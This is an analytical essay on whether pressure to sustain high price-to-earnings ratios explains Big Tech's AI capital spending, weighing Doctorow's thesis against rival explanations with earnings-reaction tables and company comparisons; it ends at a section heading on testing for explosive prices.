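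Anthropic's flat share price suggests that investors expected rivals to gain some of the business OpenAI was losing. If they had expected overall demand for AI to weaken, Anthropic's shares would probably have fallen too.

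## The argument that mature technology companies must keep growing like young ones

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had very profitable businesses long before they began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology critic, thinks the success of those businesses explains the spending. A company that dominates its market has few customers left to win, but its share price still depends on growth. Doctorow argues that its managers therefore promote one new technology after another to persuade investors that growth will continue.

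### Doctorow's argument

Doctorow set out the argument in March 2025 in an essay, *Two weak spots in Big Tech economics*. He returned to it that December in a speech, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, and again in a 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. A reverse centaur, in his usage, is a person who has to serve a machine. The argument runs as follows:

1. A dominant company runs out of new customers. Google has about 90% of the search market, so it can't double its number of users.
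2. Investors have been paying a high price for the company's shares because they expect it to grow. When Doctorow wrote the essay, Amazon's P/E was 37.65, while the P/E of Target, a US chain of stores, was 13.34.
3. The high share price is an advantage in itself. Amazon can offer its own shares to an engineer or to the owners of a start-up, and it can create more shares whenever it likes. Target has to offer dollars, which it gets only by selling things.
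4. When growth ends, investors will pay only a mature company's P/E, so the share price collapses. Staff who took part of their pay in shares then leave, just when the company needs them to recover.
5. Managers, who own many shares themselves, therefore need new growth or a convincing story about it. Doctorow lists the metaverse (shared virtual worlds), cryptocurrency and AI as stories of this kind. He adds in *How much (little) are the AI companies making?* that such a venture doesn't have to succeed. It only has to look plausible until the next one comes along.
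6. AI offers a very large story because it promises investors a share of other companies' wage bills. In a passage of the speech that Willison (2025) quotes, an employer replaces a worker with AI, keeps half the salary and pays the other half to the AI company.

For a worker who earns $100,000, that would bring the AI company $50,000 a year. Doctorow puts the total market at $13 trillion, a figure he attributes to Morgan Stanley. A company that has run out of people to show advertisements to could still have almost all of this market left to win.

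Doctorow objects to ventures whose main use is to impress investors, but he does not think everything these companies do is for show. Facebook paid phone companies around the world to favour its service, and he counts that as an attempt at real growth because it brought in real users.

The book extends the argument beyond technology companies. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety* quotes the book's account of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business, as a gamble that investors would start to see a "mature" carmaker as a technology company. General Motors had no high P/E to defend, so managers may tell growth stories to win a high share price as well as to keep one, and the desire to win one could affect almost any company.

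### Other explanations for the same behaviour

The economist Michael Jensen made a related argument in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity* (2005), after the dot-com boom and the collapse of the energy company Enron. He argued that when a share price is so high that the company could justify it only by luck, managers who try to justify it anyway make risky investments and acquisitions, and some end up falsifying the accounts. Jensen guessed that Enron was worth about $30 billion when investors valued it at about $70 billion. Its managers destroyed that value by trying to defend the extra $40 billion. He also pointed out that takeovers don't solve the problem. A buyer can profit from taking over a cheap, badly run company, but not from buying an overpriced one and letting the price fall.

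Jensen's argument depends on shares being overvalued, while Doctorow's depends only on a high P/E. A high P/E is reasonable for a company that will grow fast, and its managers can justify its share price by doing their jobs.

Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that share prices can distort managers' decisions even when investors are not fooled. In his model, managers care about today's share price as well as the company's long-term value. Investors cannot see everything a company does, so they judge its prospects partly by its current profit. Managers can raise that profit by putting off worthwhile spending. Suppose investors expect every company to add $1 billion to its profit this way, and subtract $1 billion from whatever it reports. A company that puts off no spending and reports $10 billion then looks as if it earned $9 billion, so its managers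 have to put off spending too to get a fair share price.

Taken literally, Stein's model predicts too little investment, the opposite of the AI boom. But Lucian Bebchuk and Lars Stole showed in 1993 that the same concern for the current share price can produce too much investment when investors can see how much a company invests but not how good the investments are. A manager then spends heavily to look confident. Data-centre spending fits this well, because companies report it every quarter and outsiders can't yet tell what it will earn.

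Ed Zitron blames investors' values more than any calculation about the P/E. In *The Rot Economy* (2023), he argued that investors reward growth above everything else, including good products and lasting profit. In *Bursting Bubbles* (2026), he adds that financiers, promoters and a compliant press also keep prices rising. His explanation covers start-ups that have no profit and therefore no P/E. But if the demand for growth affects every company, it doesn't explain why mature technology companies in particular spend so much on AI.

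*Careless People*, a memoir by the former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams, has prompted two more explanations. In *How the new era of CEO supervillains are trapped in their own ideology* (2026), Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, suggests that founders see business as a contest in which small newcomers defeat large old companies. They won that way themselves, so they fear becoming the next losers. They also expect to grow 20% a year forever. Gelman thinks these two beliefs together make them desperate.

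Wynn-Williams attributes Facebook's push into foreign markets to Mark Zuckerberg's need to dominate. In his review, *Sarah Wynn-Williams's 'Careless People'*, Doctorow accepts this but adds a "material pressure" from the share price. These motives are hard to separate by watching one company, because an anxious founder and a founder with a high share price to protect may do the same thing. Comparing companies should help. If Doctorow is right, the companies with the most share value to lose should chase new growth hardest, whereas if Gelman is right, the companies still run by their founders should do so, whatever their P/E.

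A commenter on Gelman's post thought beliefs were secondary. Serving one more user costs a digital company almost nothing, and each new user can make the service more valuable to the others, so one company tends to take most of the market. That company must then defend itself against any new technology that might draw its users away. On this view, Meta would have to invest in AI even if its shares were cheap, because AI could replace part of what people use social media for.

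### Whether a full market ends growth

A company with no new users to find can still increase revenue by raising prices, showing more advertisements or starting another business. Doctorow gives this too little weight in the first step of his argument. Alphabet's revenue grew about fivefold in the ten years to 2024, although Google already dominated search at the start. The venture capital firm Compound makes the same point about the largest US technology companies in *Investing & Company Building* (2026), arguing that their shares did well because profits repeatedly grew fast enough to justify high P/Es.

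Doctorow replies that some of this growth harmed users. He argues that Google made its search results worse so that people would have to search more often and see more advertisements. In Penn State's *Episode 306*, he cites memos from Google's antitrust trial as evidence that slowing growth had alarmed the company in 2019. Even if he is right about how Google grew, the extra revenue was real. Growth is harder to find in a full market, but managers can still achieve it and don't have to rely on stories alone.

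### How far the share price would fall

If profit stays the same and only the P/E changes, the loss is easy to calculate:

**fall in share price = 1 − mature P/E / current P/E**

For Amazon and Target this gives 1 − 13.34/37.65, or 65%, which Doctorow rounds to two-thirds. The same formula gives a fall of 93% for another of his comparisons, from mid-2025, between Tesla at $118 per dollar of profit and Ford at $8.60. (Doctorow writes of each dollar a company "brings in", but these figures are P/Es.)

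By late 2026, the typical technology company's share price would have fallen much less if investors had started valuing it as a mature company. The table still uses Target's old ratio as the mature level but replaces Amazon's with the forward P/E of the US technology sector.

| Starting point | P/E | Fall to a P/E of 13.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, March 2025 | 37.65 | 65% |
| Technology sector, October 2025 | 32 | 58% |
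| Technology sector, early November 2026 | about 17 | about 22% |

Amazon is not in that sector, and ratios based on forecast profit are usually lower than those based on past profit, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Amazon's own P/E has probably fallen too, since profits at the largest technology companies have grown faster than their share prices. By November 2026 the sector's P/E was slightly lower than the S&P 500's, so its average company had no premium to defend. This weakens Doctorow's argument as an explanation of spending in late 2026, although companies made many of their plans when the premium was still large.

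Target is also a doubtful guide to what Amazon would be worth without growth, because much of Amazon's profit comes from renting out computing power rather than selling goods. Under the steady-growth formula, a company that grows 3% a year, earns 30% on new investment and has an 8% cost of capital has a P/E of 18. If investors valued Amazon like such a company, its P/E would fall 52%, from 37.65 to 18.

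The P/E can also fall gradually, rather than in a day as Doctorow's essay describes. If Amazon's ratio slid from 37.65 to 13.34 over ten years while its profit grew 11% a year, the share price would end the decade where it started. Shareholders would have earned very little, but managers would have had no crash to fear.

### Whether investors already expect the slowdown

Investors know that no company can grow fast for ever, and they allow for this in the price they pay. An expected slowdown therefore causes no sudden loss when it arrives. In the earlier two-company example, the fast-growing company's profit grows 15% a year for ten years and 3% a year after that, just as investors expect.

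| | At the start | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's profit | $10 billion | $20 billion | $36 billion |
| P/E | 29 | 20 | 15 |
| Market value | $289 billion | $405 billion | $544 billion |

The P/E falls by almost half, but the market value rises throughout. Including the payments they receive, shareholders earn 9% in each of the ten years and lose nothing when fast growth ends. Shareholders lose heavily when growth halts only if it halts sooner than investors expected. Doctorow leaves out this condition when he writes that anyone still holding a growth stock at that point is certain to lose heavily.

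In Doctorow's own examples, share prices fell after surprises. Meta lost about $250 billion of market value in one day in 2022 after reporting slightly less growth than investors had expected. The Tyee's *Cory Doctorow Predicts AI Bubble Will Burst* (2026) reports that the book also cites Nvidia, which lost $600 billion in a day in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a much cheaper AI model. Nvidia still had room to grow in its market, and its share price later recovered.

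The best reply is that nobody knows when growth will end, so it nearly always ends earlier or later than investors expect. Suppose investors think a company with $10 billion of profit is equally likely to grow fast for ten more years, which would make it worth $289 billion, or to be mature already, which would make it worth $150 billion. They would pay about $220 billion for it. When they learn which is true, the price rises or falls by 32%. An investor who owns shares in fifty such companies can expect the gains and losses to roughly cancel out, but a chief executive runs only one, and so has a strong reason to prevent the bad outcome or delay investors' discovery that growth has ended.

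Investors may allow for that motive as well and treat all AI announcements with suspicion, but the pressure to make them remains. As in Stein's model, a company that made none might look worse than it was, because investors would assume it had nothing to announce.

Postponing bad news can be very expensive for long-term shareholders. Suppose a company is really worth $150 billion, but investors still believe it is worth $289 billion. Its managers keep up that belief for three more years by spending $10 billion a year on a project that earns nothing. At a 9% cost of capital, the project wastes about $25 billion in today's money, a sixth of what the company is really worth. Managers and shareholders who sell within the three years still gain, at the expense of whoever buys from them. A founder who intends to keep the shares for decades has much less to gain from this.

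### What it costs to pay in shares

Doctorow calls shares a currency that a company can create by typing zeroes into a spreadsheet, but issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders' stakes.

A company with a billion shares priced at $100 each is worth $100 billion. If it issues 10 million new shares to buy a start-up worth $1 billion, the enlarged company is worth $101 billion, and the old shareholders' 99.01% of it is worth $100 billion. If it buys the start-up with $1 billion of its cash instead, they own all of a company worth $100 billion, so the two methods cost them the same.

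A high P/E doesn't change this result. To pay $1 billion in shares, Amazon at a P/E of 37.65 gives up a claim on $27 million of its current yearly profit, while Target at 13.34 gives up a claim on $75 million. But if investors are right about Amazon's growth, the $27 million will grow much faster than the $75 million, and Amazon's shareholders are giving up that growth too. Doctorow also thinks Tesla can borrow far more cheaply than Ford by offering its shares as security, but $1 billion of Tesla shares is no better security than $1 billion of Ford's, because a lender cares about what the shares would sell for.

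Paying with shares is cheap for a company if they trade for more than they are worth. In the same example, suppose the shares trade at $100 but are really worth $50. The company again issues 10 million of them for the $1 billion start-up. Its old shareholders then own 99.01% of a business worth $51 billion. Their stake is worth about $50.5 billion, which is $0.5 billion more than before, and the start-up's owners have lost the same amount. This is the best defence of Doctorow's claim, but it makes his argument depend on overpriced shares, as Jensen's does.

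Paying in shares is useful even when they are fairly priced, because it saves cash. That matters more now that free cash flow is negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. Many companies give up that benefit by spending cash to buy back roughly as many shares as they issue to staff. US stock exchanges also limit share issuance, generally requiring a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of those it already has.

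The dilution objection weakens Doctorow's claim about free money more than his warning about staff leaving. If an engineer has been promised $400,000 of shares over four years and the price falls 65%, the package is worth $140,000. The employer can add $260,000 of new shares at the low price, which dilutes its owners further, or risk losing the engineer to a competitor. Paying all staff what they expected would take nearly three times as many shares as before. The risk of losing staff is smaller if competitors' share prices fall at the same time, because their offers shrink too.

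### Pressure, spending and waste

In *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh* (2025), Doctorow wrote that the book's thesis is that companies that already dominate their markets drive the AI bubble. This thesis combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | How it could be true and the next claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Managers feel pressure to look like a growing company | Internal memos, the terms of their pay | They would have built the same data centres anyway |
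| The pressure causes the AI spending | Companies under more pressure spend more than similar companies under less | The data centres could still earn more than they cost |
| The spending is wasted | Revenue from the data centres fails to cover their cost | – |

Managers can feel the pressure and still have sufficient other reasons to spend. Amazon's cloud customers have signed contracts for years of future services, and Amazon would want to fulfil them even if it had no interest in its share price. Fear of a competitor could also be enough. *The "dogshit economics" of AI according to Cory Doctorow*, a reply to his 2025 essay, suggests the simpler reason that the largest companies had a lot of spare money and wanted to use it. That explanation was better in 2025 than it is today, because three of those companies now spend more than their operations bring in.

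The pressure to keep growing may also explain only part of the spending. The four largest companies plan to spend $740 billion in 2026. If they would have spent $500 billion without the pressure, it accounts for about a third of the total. Nobody can observe what they would have spent, so the nearest substitute is to compare companies that have similar opportunities but different amounts of share value to protect.

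Spending for a bad reason can still pay off. A data centre built to impress investors earns the same rent as one built to serve customers, and the payback test doesn't include motive. But a bad motive is still a warning sign, because managers who spend to impress investors are likely to be less careful about what they buy.

Doctorow thinks a bubble can leave something useful behind. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (2023), he points out that the telecoms company WorldCom was a gigantic fraud but left optical fibre that people still use. In *Bubbles are REALLY evil* (2026), he contrasts WorldCom with Enron, which he thinks left nothing worth having. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* predicts that the AI boom will end in a recession and many bankruptcies, but argues that it still has benefits. When a bubble leaves something useful, investors lose their money but other people can use what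 it bought. AI servers will be of less use afterwards than fibre was, because they don't last as long.

His evidence for waste has aged much faster than the rest of his argument. In mid-2025 he relied on Zitron's totals, which showed the AI industry spending $370.8 billion that year to bring in $32.3 billion. By November 2026, Damodaran put revenue from AI products and services at about $250 billion a year. The two estimates may not cover the same products, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly eightfold increase. Doctorow also wrote that AI becomes more expensive to run as it gains users. Anthropic's total serving costs rise with use, but they equal only about 15% of its revenue. None of this bears on whether managers feel pressure from the share price.

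Whether AI is useful is also a separate question from whether AI investment is a bubble. Pellon (2026), in *The conflation problem*, objects that Doctorow treats the two as the same, and cites studies in which AI raised productivity on particular tasks by 14% to 55%. Doctorow concedes part of this in *AI solipsists and AI cynics* (2026). He still says that AI can't do the jobs it is replacing, but also that someone can think it a good investment without believing that it works. A useful technology can also be a bad investment, since competition could pass most of the gains to customers.

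## Testing whether share-price pressure drives spending on AI

Nobody outside these companies can observe why their managers spend, but different motives should produce different patterns of spending. Four explanations compete.

| Explanation | Which companies should spend most | What should happen if investors turn against the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price pressure | Those with the highest P/Es to protect | Companies cut their plans |
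| Profitable demand | Those with customers waiting for capacity | Plans hold while customers wait |
| Defence of the existing business | Those whose main product AI could replace | Plans hold while the threat lasts |
| Founders' beliefs | Those whose founders control the votes | Plans hold while the founder can pay |

Alphabet fits all four explanations. It had a high P/E, has cloud customers waiting, earns most of its money from a search engine that chatbots could replace, and has founders who hold a majority of the votes. Companies that fit only some of the explanations are more informative. Apple has a high P/E but no cloud business. Meta has a controlling founder and rents out little computing power, while Microsoft has many cloud customers and no controlling founder.

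### How investors reacted to spending plans

If managers spend on AI to support the share price, announcing more spending should usually help it. The table covers most of the four companies' announcements over twelve months. An asterisk marks a price change in trading outside normal hours, and all other changes are at the close.

| Date | Company | Spending news | Revenue news | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
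| October 2025 | Meta | 2025 plan raised to $70–72 billion | Total +26% | −11% |
| | Microsoft | Faster growth in spending | Azure +40% | −3% |
| | Alphabet | 2025 plan raised to $91–93 billion | Cloud +34% | +3% |
| | Amazon | 2025 plan raised to $125 billion | Cloud +20% | +10% |
| January–February 2026 | Meta | $115–135 billion for 2026 | Total +24% | +10% |
| | Microsoft | Record quarter, $37.5 billion | Azure +39% | −10% |
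| | Alphabet | $175–185 billion for 2026 | Cloud +48% | −1% |
| | Amazon | $200 billion for 2026 | Cloud +24% | −6% |
| April 2026 | Alphabet | Raised to $180–190 billion | Cloud +63% | +7%* |
| | Meta | Raised to $125–145 billion | Total +33% | −6%* |
| | Microsoft | About $190 billion | Total +18% | Flat* |
| July 2026 | Alphabet | Raised to $195–205 billion | Cloud +82% | −7% |
| | Microsoft | About $175 billion | Record profit | +10%* |
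| October 2026 | Meta | Low end raised to $135 billion | Total +26% | −7% |
| | Alphabet | Unchanged, with a large rise in 2027 | Total +25%, below forecasts | −13% |
| | Microsoft | Cut to $170 billion | Azure +48% | Slightly down |
| | Amazon | Unchanged, with a rise in 2027 | Cloud +39% | −1% |

The shares clearly rose in only five of the seventeen cases, and four of those came before May 2026. The fifth was Microsoft in July. Analysts had expected it to spend more than $190 billion in 2026 (金融界, *谷歌云暴涨82%难掩天量开支隐忧，七巨头“AI信仰”松动*, 2026), but it then announced plans to spend $175 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Investors may have been responding to the lower figure as well as the record profit. Jason Lemire, an investment manager quoted by 金融界, said that investors used to think more spending was better and now prefer less.

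Share-price moves outside normal trading hours can mislead because they may shrink or reverse by the next close. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Microsoft gained about 4% and Amazon lost about 7% in late trading in October 2026. By the next close, Microsoft was slightly down. Amazon's loss had shrunk to 1.4%, less than the S&P 500's 1.8% fall that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tumble amid Big Tech earnings misses, AI spending fears* (2026). Meta's fall in April, however, lasted into the next day, when its shares had their worst drop in six months, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shares Plunge on Rising Concern About AI Spending Spree* (2026).

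Share-price reactions also reflect several pieces of news at once. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, their worst day since the company listed, according to the Associated Press' *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Investors were worried about spending, but Chittum reports that they were also worried about search revenue, which grew 12%, down from 19% at the start of the year and below the 15% analysts had expected. The company lost about $500 billion of market value although its total revenue was up 25%. That is good evidence that investors punish a large company for slowing down, as Doctorow says. But the share price fell even though Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled, so success in AI did not protect it.

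A higher spending plan doesn't always mean more computing power. Amazon's Andy Jassy gave higher memory chip prices as the main reason for raising the company's 2026 plan in July, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

By the autumn of 2026, then, a manager who wanted a quick rise in the share price had little reason to announce more spending. Yet Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all said they would spend more in 2027. Existing contracts explain part of this, since Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, but not why a company would announce a further increase.

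The table can't show what would happen to a company that gave up on AI, because none of the four has done so. Managers might accept a 7% fall in the share price for spending if they expected a 30% fall for stopping. The closest tests are two cuts to spending plans in October. Tesla reduced its 2026 plan to about $20 billion and its shares fell more than 3%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026), but its revenue was flat and other technology shares also fell that day. Microsoft cut its plan only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

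### Meta's collapse and recovery, 2022–2023

Meta has already been through the kind of share-price collapse that Doctorow describes. On 2 February 2022 it reported that Facebook's daily users had fallen slightly for the first time. Revenue had grown 20% in the quarter just ended, but Meta forecast growth of only 3% to 11% in the next one, partly because Apple had made it harder to track iPhone users for advertising. Meta's shares fell 26% the next day.

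The company had already presented the metaverse as its next source of growth, changing its name from Facebook to Meta in October 2021 to promote it. Reality Labs, the division building the metaverse, lost $10.2 billion that year and $13.7 billion in 2022. In October 2022 Meta reported that revenue had shrunk 4% and profit had halved, and forecast that costs would rise to as much as $101 billion in 2023. Its shares fell another 25% in a day.

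| | Share price | Past year's profit per share | P/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2022, before the fall | $323 | $13.77 | 23 |
| 3 November 2022, the low | $89 | $10.49 | 8 |
| End of 2023 | $354 | $14.87 | 24 |

Meta's profit per share fell by about a quarter, and its P/E fell by almost two-thirds, to 8. That was well below the 13 that Doctorow uses for Target, so investors were pricing Meta as if its business would shrink.

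In October 2022, Altimeter Capital, an investment firm that owned Meta shares, published a letter urging the company to cut staff by 20%, reduce capital spending and limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Meta laid off 11,000 people in November. In February 2023, Mark Zuckerberg promised a "year of efficiency", and the company lowered its forecasts for costs and capital spending and announced a $40 billion share buyback. The shares rose 23% the next day. Meta's costs in 2023 were $88 billion, about the same as in 2022, and its staff shrank by more than a fifth.

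The fall supports Doctorow's account of what happens when growth disappoints, but the rest of the story fits it less well. Promoting the metaverse did not keep the P/E up, and investors bid up Meta's shares when it spent less than it had planned. The cuts were not the only reason the shares rose. Revenue growth also recovered to 16% in 2023, and technology shares in general rose strongly.

Zuckerberg kept funding Reality Labs, the project that investors disliked most. Its loss grew to $16.1 billion in 2023 while the rest of the company cut costs. He had bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, when Facebook's revenue was growing more than 50% a year and the company didn't need a new growth story for investors. Both facts suggest that he believed in the technology and had enough votes to ignore shareholders who didn't.

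### Apple's high P/E without heavy spending

Apple's capital spending is very small for a company its size. If investors gave high P/Es only to companies with expensive AI plans, Apple's P/E would have been low. The figures below are for calendar 2025, with the P/E at the end of the year.

| | P/E | Revenue growth | Capital spending as a share of revenue | Planned rise in capital spending, 2026 |
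|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 34 | 10% | 3% | – |
| Amazon | 32 | 12% | 18% | 72% |
| Microsoft | 30 | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| Alphabet | 29 | 15% | 23% | 113–124% |
| Meta | 28 | 22% | 36% | 87–101% |

Apple had the highest P/E, the slowest growth and by far the lowest spending. The two companies with the lowest P/Es planned the largest increases, the opposite of what we would expect if share-price pressure drove spending. The pattern doesn't support that explanation, though it could be chance, because there are only five companies and one-off gains and charges can move a P/E by a point or two.

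Apple's revenue was slightly lower in the financial year 2024 than in 2022, yet its P/E rose over that time from about 25 to more than 30. Investors evidently valued something other than revenue growth, perhaps loyal customers, a growing services business and large, regular share buybacks. When Alphabet's shares fell in July 2026, 金融界 ran a headline describing Apple as the only large technology company to avoid the trouble.

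Apple is an imperfect comparison because it makes most of its money from devices and can pay others for AI. It licenses models from Google instead of building enough data centres to match them. Apple also promoted AI heavily in 2024, advertising a set of features called Apple Intelligence, then postponed the most ambitious ones. The need to impress investors could explain that campaign, but a company can evidently promote its AI without spending as much as Amazon on data centres.

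### Founder-controlled and private companies

Shareholders can press some managers harder than others. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half at Alphabet, so other shareholders cannot vote them out. Shareholders of Microsoft and Amazon could, at least in principle, replace the board. If shareholder pressure caused the spending, Meta and Alphabet should be more restrained than Microsoft and Amazon, but they planned the largest increases for 2026.

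This fits the explanation based on founders' beliefs, but voting control doesn't remove all share-price pressure, because founders and their staff still own shares. Alphabet and Meta also had other reasons to raise spending quickly. Google Cloud was growing faster than its two main rivals, and Meta was preparing its Muse agent, which it says takes a lot of computing power to run. According to Fitzgerald, Meta expects to cut Muse's running cost more than tenfold within a year and to profit from it later. Meta has few outside customers waiting for its computing power, so it is relying more on its own forecast than a cloud company has to.

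OpenAI has no listed shares, yet it will spend more than twice its revenue in 2026, a far higher ratio than any of the four listed companies. So a company can spend heavily on AI without a stock-market price. But OpenAI is young and funds its spending by selling new shares privately, so its valuation matters at least as much to it as Amazon's does to Amazon.

ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok, is a better match for Meta because it is also profitable and sells advertising to a huge audience. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan, or about $23 billion, in 2026. That was roughly an eighth of its yearly revenue, compared with more than a third for Meta in 2025. ByteDance's much lower spending relative to revenue fits the share-price explanation, but US export controls make the comparison unreliable because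 they prevented ByteDance from freely buying the best chips.

### Whether the large companies are mature

Doctorow's argument applies to companies whose growth is running out. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue grew 22% at Alphabet, 18% at Microsoft, 17% at Amazon and 33% at Meta (Jackson, 2026, *Alphabet leads Mag 7 earnings as AI revenues accelerate across Big Tech*). The median large US company in Chan and colleagues' study grew about 11%, even with dividends reinvested, so by that standard none of the four is mature.

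Separating out the cloud businesses changes the result. The last column below shows what remains after subtracting cloud revenue from total revenue in both years. The figures for Amazon and Microsoft are approximate because they rely on total revenue calculated from rounded ratios.

| Growth, third quarter of 2026 | All revenue | Cloud | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 25% | 103% | 11% |
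| Microsoft | about 19% | 48% | about 7% |
| Amazon | about 11% | 39% | about 5% |
| Meta | 26% | – | 26% |

Outside the cloud, Amazon and Microsoft were growing only a little faster than a normal economy does before adjusting for inflation. Growth slowed to 12% even in Amazon's advertising business, long one of its fastest-growing parts, according to Chittum. These figures cover only one quarter, and the timing of sales events can distort Amazon's, but Doctorow's premise looks reasonable for the older parts of these three companies. Their managers depend on AI and cloud computing for fast growth.

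Meta doesn't fit the claim that share-price pressure drives spending on AI. It already reaches a large part of the world's internet users, so it should have the least room to grow, yet its advertising revenue grew faster than any of the other three companies' older businesses. It therefore has less need than Alphabet to give investors a new reason to expect growth, but it spent a larger share of its revenue on data centres.

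Slow growth in a company's other businesses also doesn't tell us whether it spends on AI because of share-price pressure or because AI is a good opportunity. A manager whose shop grows 5% and whose cloud business grows 39% would put new money into the cloud even if the company had no share price.

### What executives say

Executives describe spending too little as the greater danger. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Alphabet could use surplus data centres for its other services. Zuckerberg said in a September 2025 interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk was "higher on the other side". In October 2026 Jassy called AI a "once in a lifetime opportunity", and Microsoft's finance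 chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply."

Pichai's and Zuckerberg's remarks are consistent with defending an existing business or believing in the technology. Hood's remark is about demand and is the easiest to check, because unfilled orders and rental prices would reveal an exaggeration. None of them mentioned the share price as a motive, but executives would have good reason not to admit that on a call with investors. Internal documents like those released in Google's antitrust trial would be better evidence, but none has yet shown managers investing in data centres to support a P/E ratio.

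Even honest statements from executives may not show whether share-price pressure drives spending on AI. An executive who fears losing customers to a rival fears both lost profit and a lower share price, and may never have separated the two.

### What studies of other companies found

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 senior financial executives and interviewed about 20 more for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Eighty percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance if profit was about to miss the company's target for the quarter. More than half said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some value. These are answers to a questionnaire, but the executives had little reason to invent behaviour that makes them look bad.

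So share-price pressure is real, and it pushes companies to cut most kinds of spending. Data centres are partly shielded because depreciation spreads their cost over several years. Spending $10 billion on research lowers this year's pre-tax profit by the full amount, whereas spending $10 billion on servers that go into use in the last quarter and should last six years lowers it by only about $0.4 billion. A manager who has to meet a profit target while looking ambitious would therefore prefer to spend on servers rather than researchers. Amazon announced about 30,000 office job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, just before planning $200 billion of capital spending for one year. That fits the pattern, though a company might also cut jobs to free up cash for good investments.

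Christopher Polk and Paola Sapienza looked for the opposite effect in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* (2009), using US data from 1963 to 2000 to test whether companies invest more when their shares are overpriced. Overpricing can't be observed directly, so they used the part of reported profit that comes from unusual accounting adjustments instead of cash as a substitute. Earlier research had found that shares in companies with large adjustments tended to do badly later. After allowing for cash flow and investment opportunities, they found that companies with larger adjustments invested more and that their shares then earned lower returns. The link was stronger at companies that spent heavily on research, which outsiders find hard to value, and at those whose shareholders traded often.

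Both conditions describe large technology companies, so this is the best general support for Doctorow's argument. But the effect was small, with a typical difference in the adjustments going with a difference of roughly 2% in investment. The adjustments are a crude substitute for overpricing, so its true effect may be several times larger, but even 10% would explain little of a planned one-year rise of more than 75%.

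John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed US companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015). The private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones 3.7%. Private companies also increased their investment much more when their opportunities improved. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to news about profit, which suggests that pressure from the stock market was the cause.

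This result suggests that, on average, having a share price to defend makes companies spend less, whereas the simplest version of the argument is that it makes them spend more. Anyone who blames share prices for the AI boom therefore has to explain why the usual effect reversed.

Bebchuk and Stole's theory offers a possible explanation, because it predicts overspending only where investors can see how much a company invests. Most of the companies in the 2015 study were far smaller than Alphabet, and few investors followed their building plans closely. But the theory also applies only if investors take heavy spending as a good sign. They sometimes did in late 2025 and early 2026, but by October 2026 they were treating it as a reason to sell.

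### Which explanations fit best

Profitable demand explains most of the spending at Amazon and Microsoft. Customers have signed contracts, both companies say they are short of capacity, and neither has a founder who can overrule shareholders. Alphabet has the same demand and also a search business to defend. Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by demand. Judging by its record in 2022 and 2023, the best guides to its behaviour are its founder's beliefs and the fear that AI will replace part of what people do on its services.

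Share-price pressure probably led these companies to announce AI plans sooner and talk about them more, particularly before 2026. It may also have made some boards less critical of large budgets while investors approved of them. But the evidence doesn't support treating it as the main cause of the spending. Apple kept a higher P/E while spending little, and the other companies kept raising their planned spending even after investors had begun to respond by selling their shares.

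The companies' 2027 spending plans, due in January and February, will be a better test, because analysts expected the four to spend nearly $950 billion that year even before share prices fell in October. If Amazon or Microsoft cuts its plan while customers are still waiting for capacity, share prices must matter more than the companies' record so far suggests, though the pressure would be reducing AI spending.

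## Weighing claims that AI shares are, or are not, a bubble

People who disagree about whether AI shares are a bubble often agree on the facts but use the word differently. "Bubble" has at least four meanings, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning | How to check it | When an answer is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Overpricing | Ask whether any plausible future profit could justify the price | Years later |
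| Explosive prices | Test whether the price has been rising faster and faster | Within months |
| Boom and crash | See whether the price later falls by, say, 40% | Within about two years |
| Overbuilding | Compare what data centres earn with what they cost | Over the equipment's useful life |

In *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, a podcast recorded in March, Thompson (2026) explained why he no longer believed that AI was a bubble. He thinks bubbles form when spending runs ahead of revenue, and AI agents had just made revenue rise sharply. His guest, Paul Kedrosky, called AI "an incredibly important technology" but was certain it was a bubble, by which he meant that companies were overbuilding. He compared it to the American railways of the 19th century, which transformed the country even though their owners eventually abandoned about half the track laid in the peak years. The two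 men could both be right, because revenue can double while companies build three times as many data centres as they need.

Overpricing is the hardest of the four to prove. Wang and Chen, following the economist Eugene Fama, explain that anyone who says a price is too high also assumes that their own estimate of the right price is correct. Valuations of Anthropic published within weeks of each other ranged from $144 billion to $1.48 trillion, so the same share price could look far too high or reasonable, depending on the valuation. Researchers can avoid this problem by using tests based only on past prices, but they then answer a narrower question.

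### Testing for explosive prices

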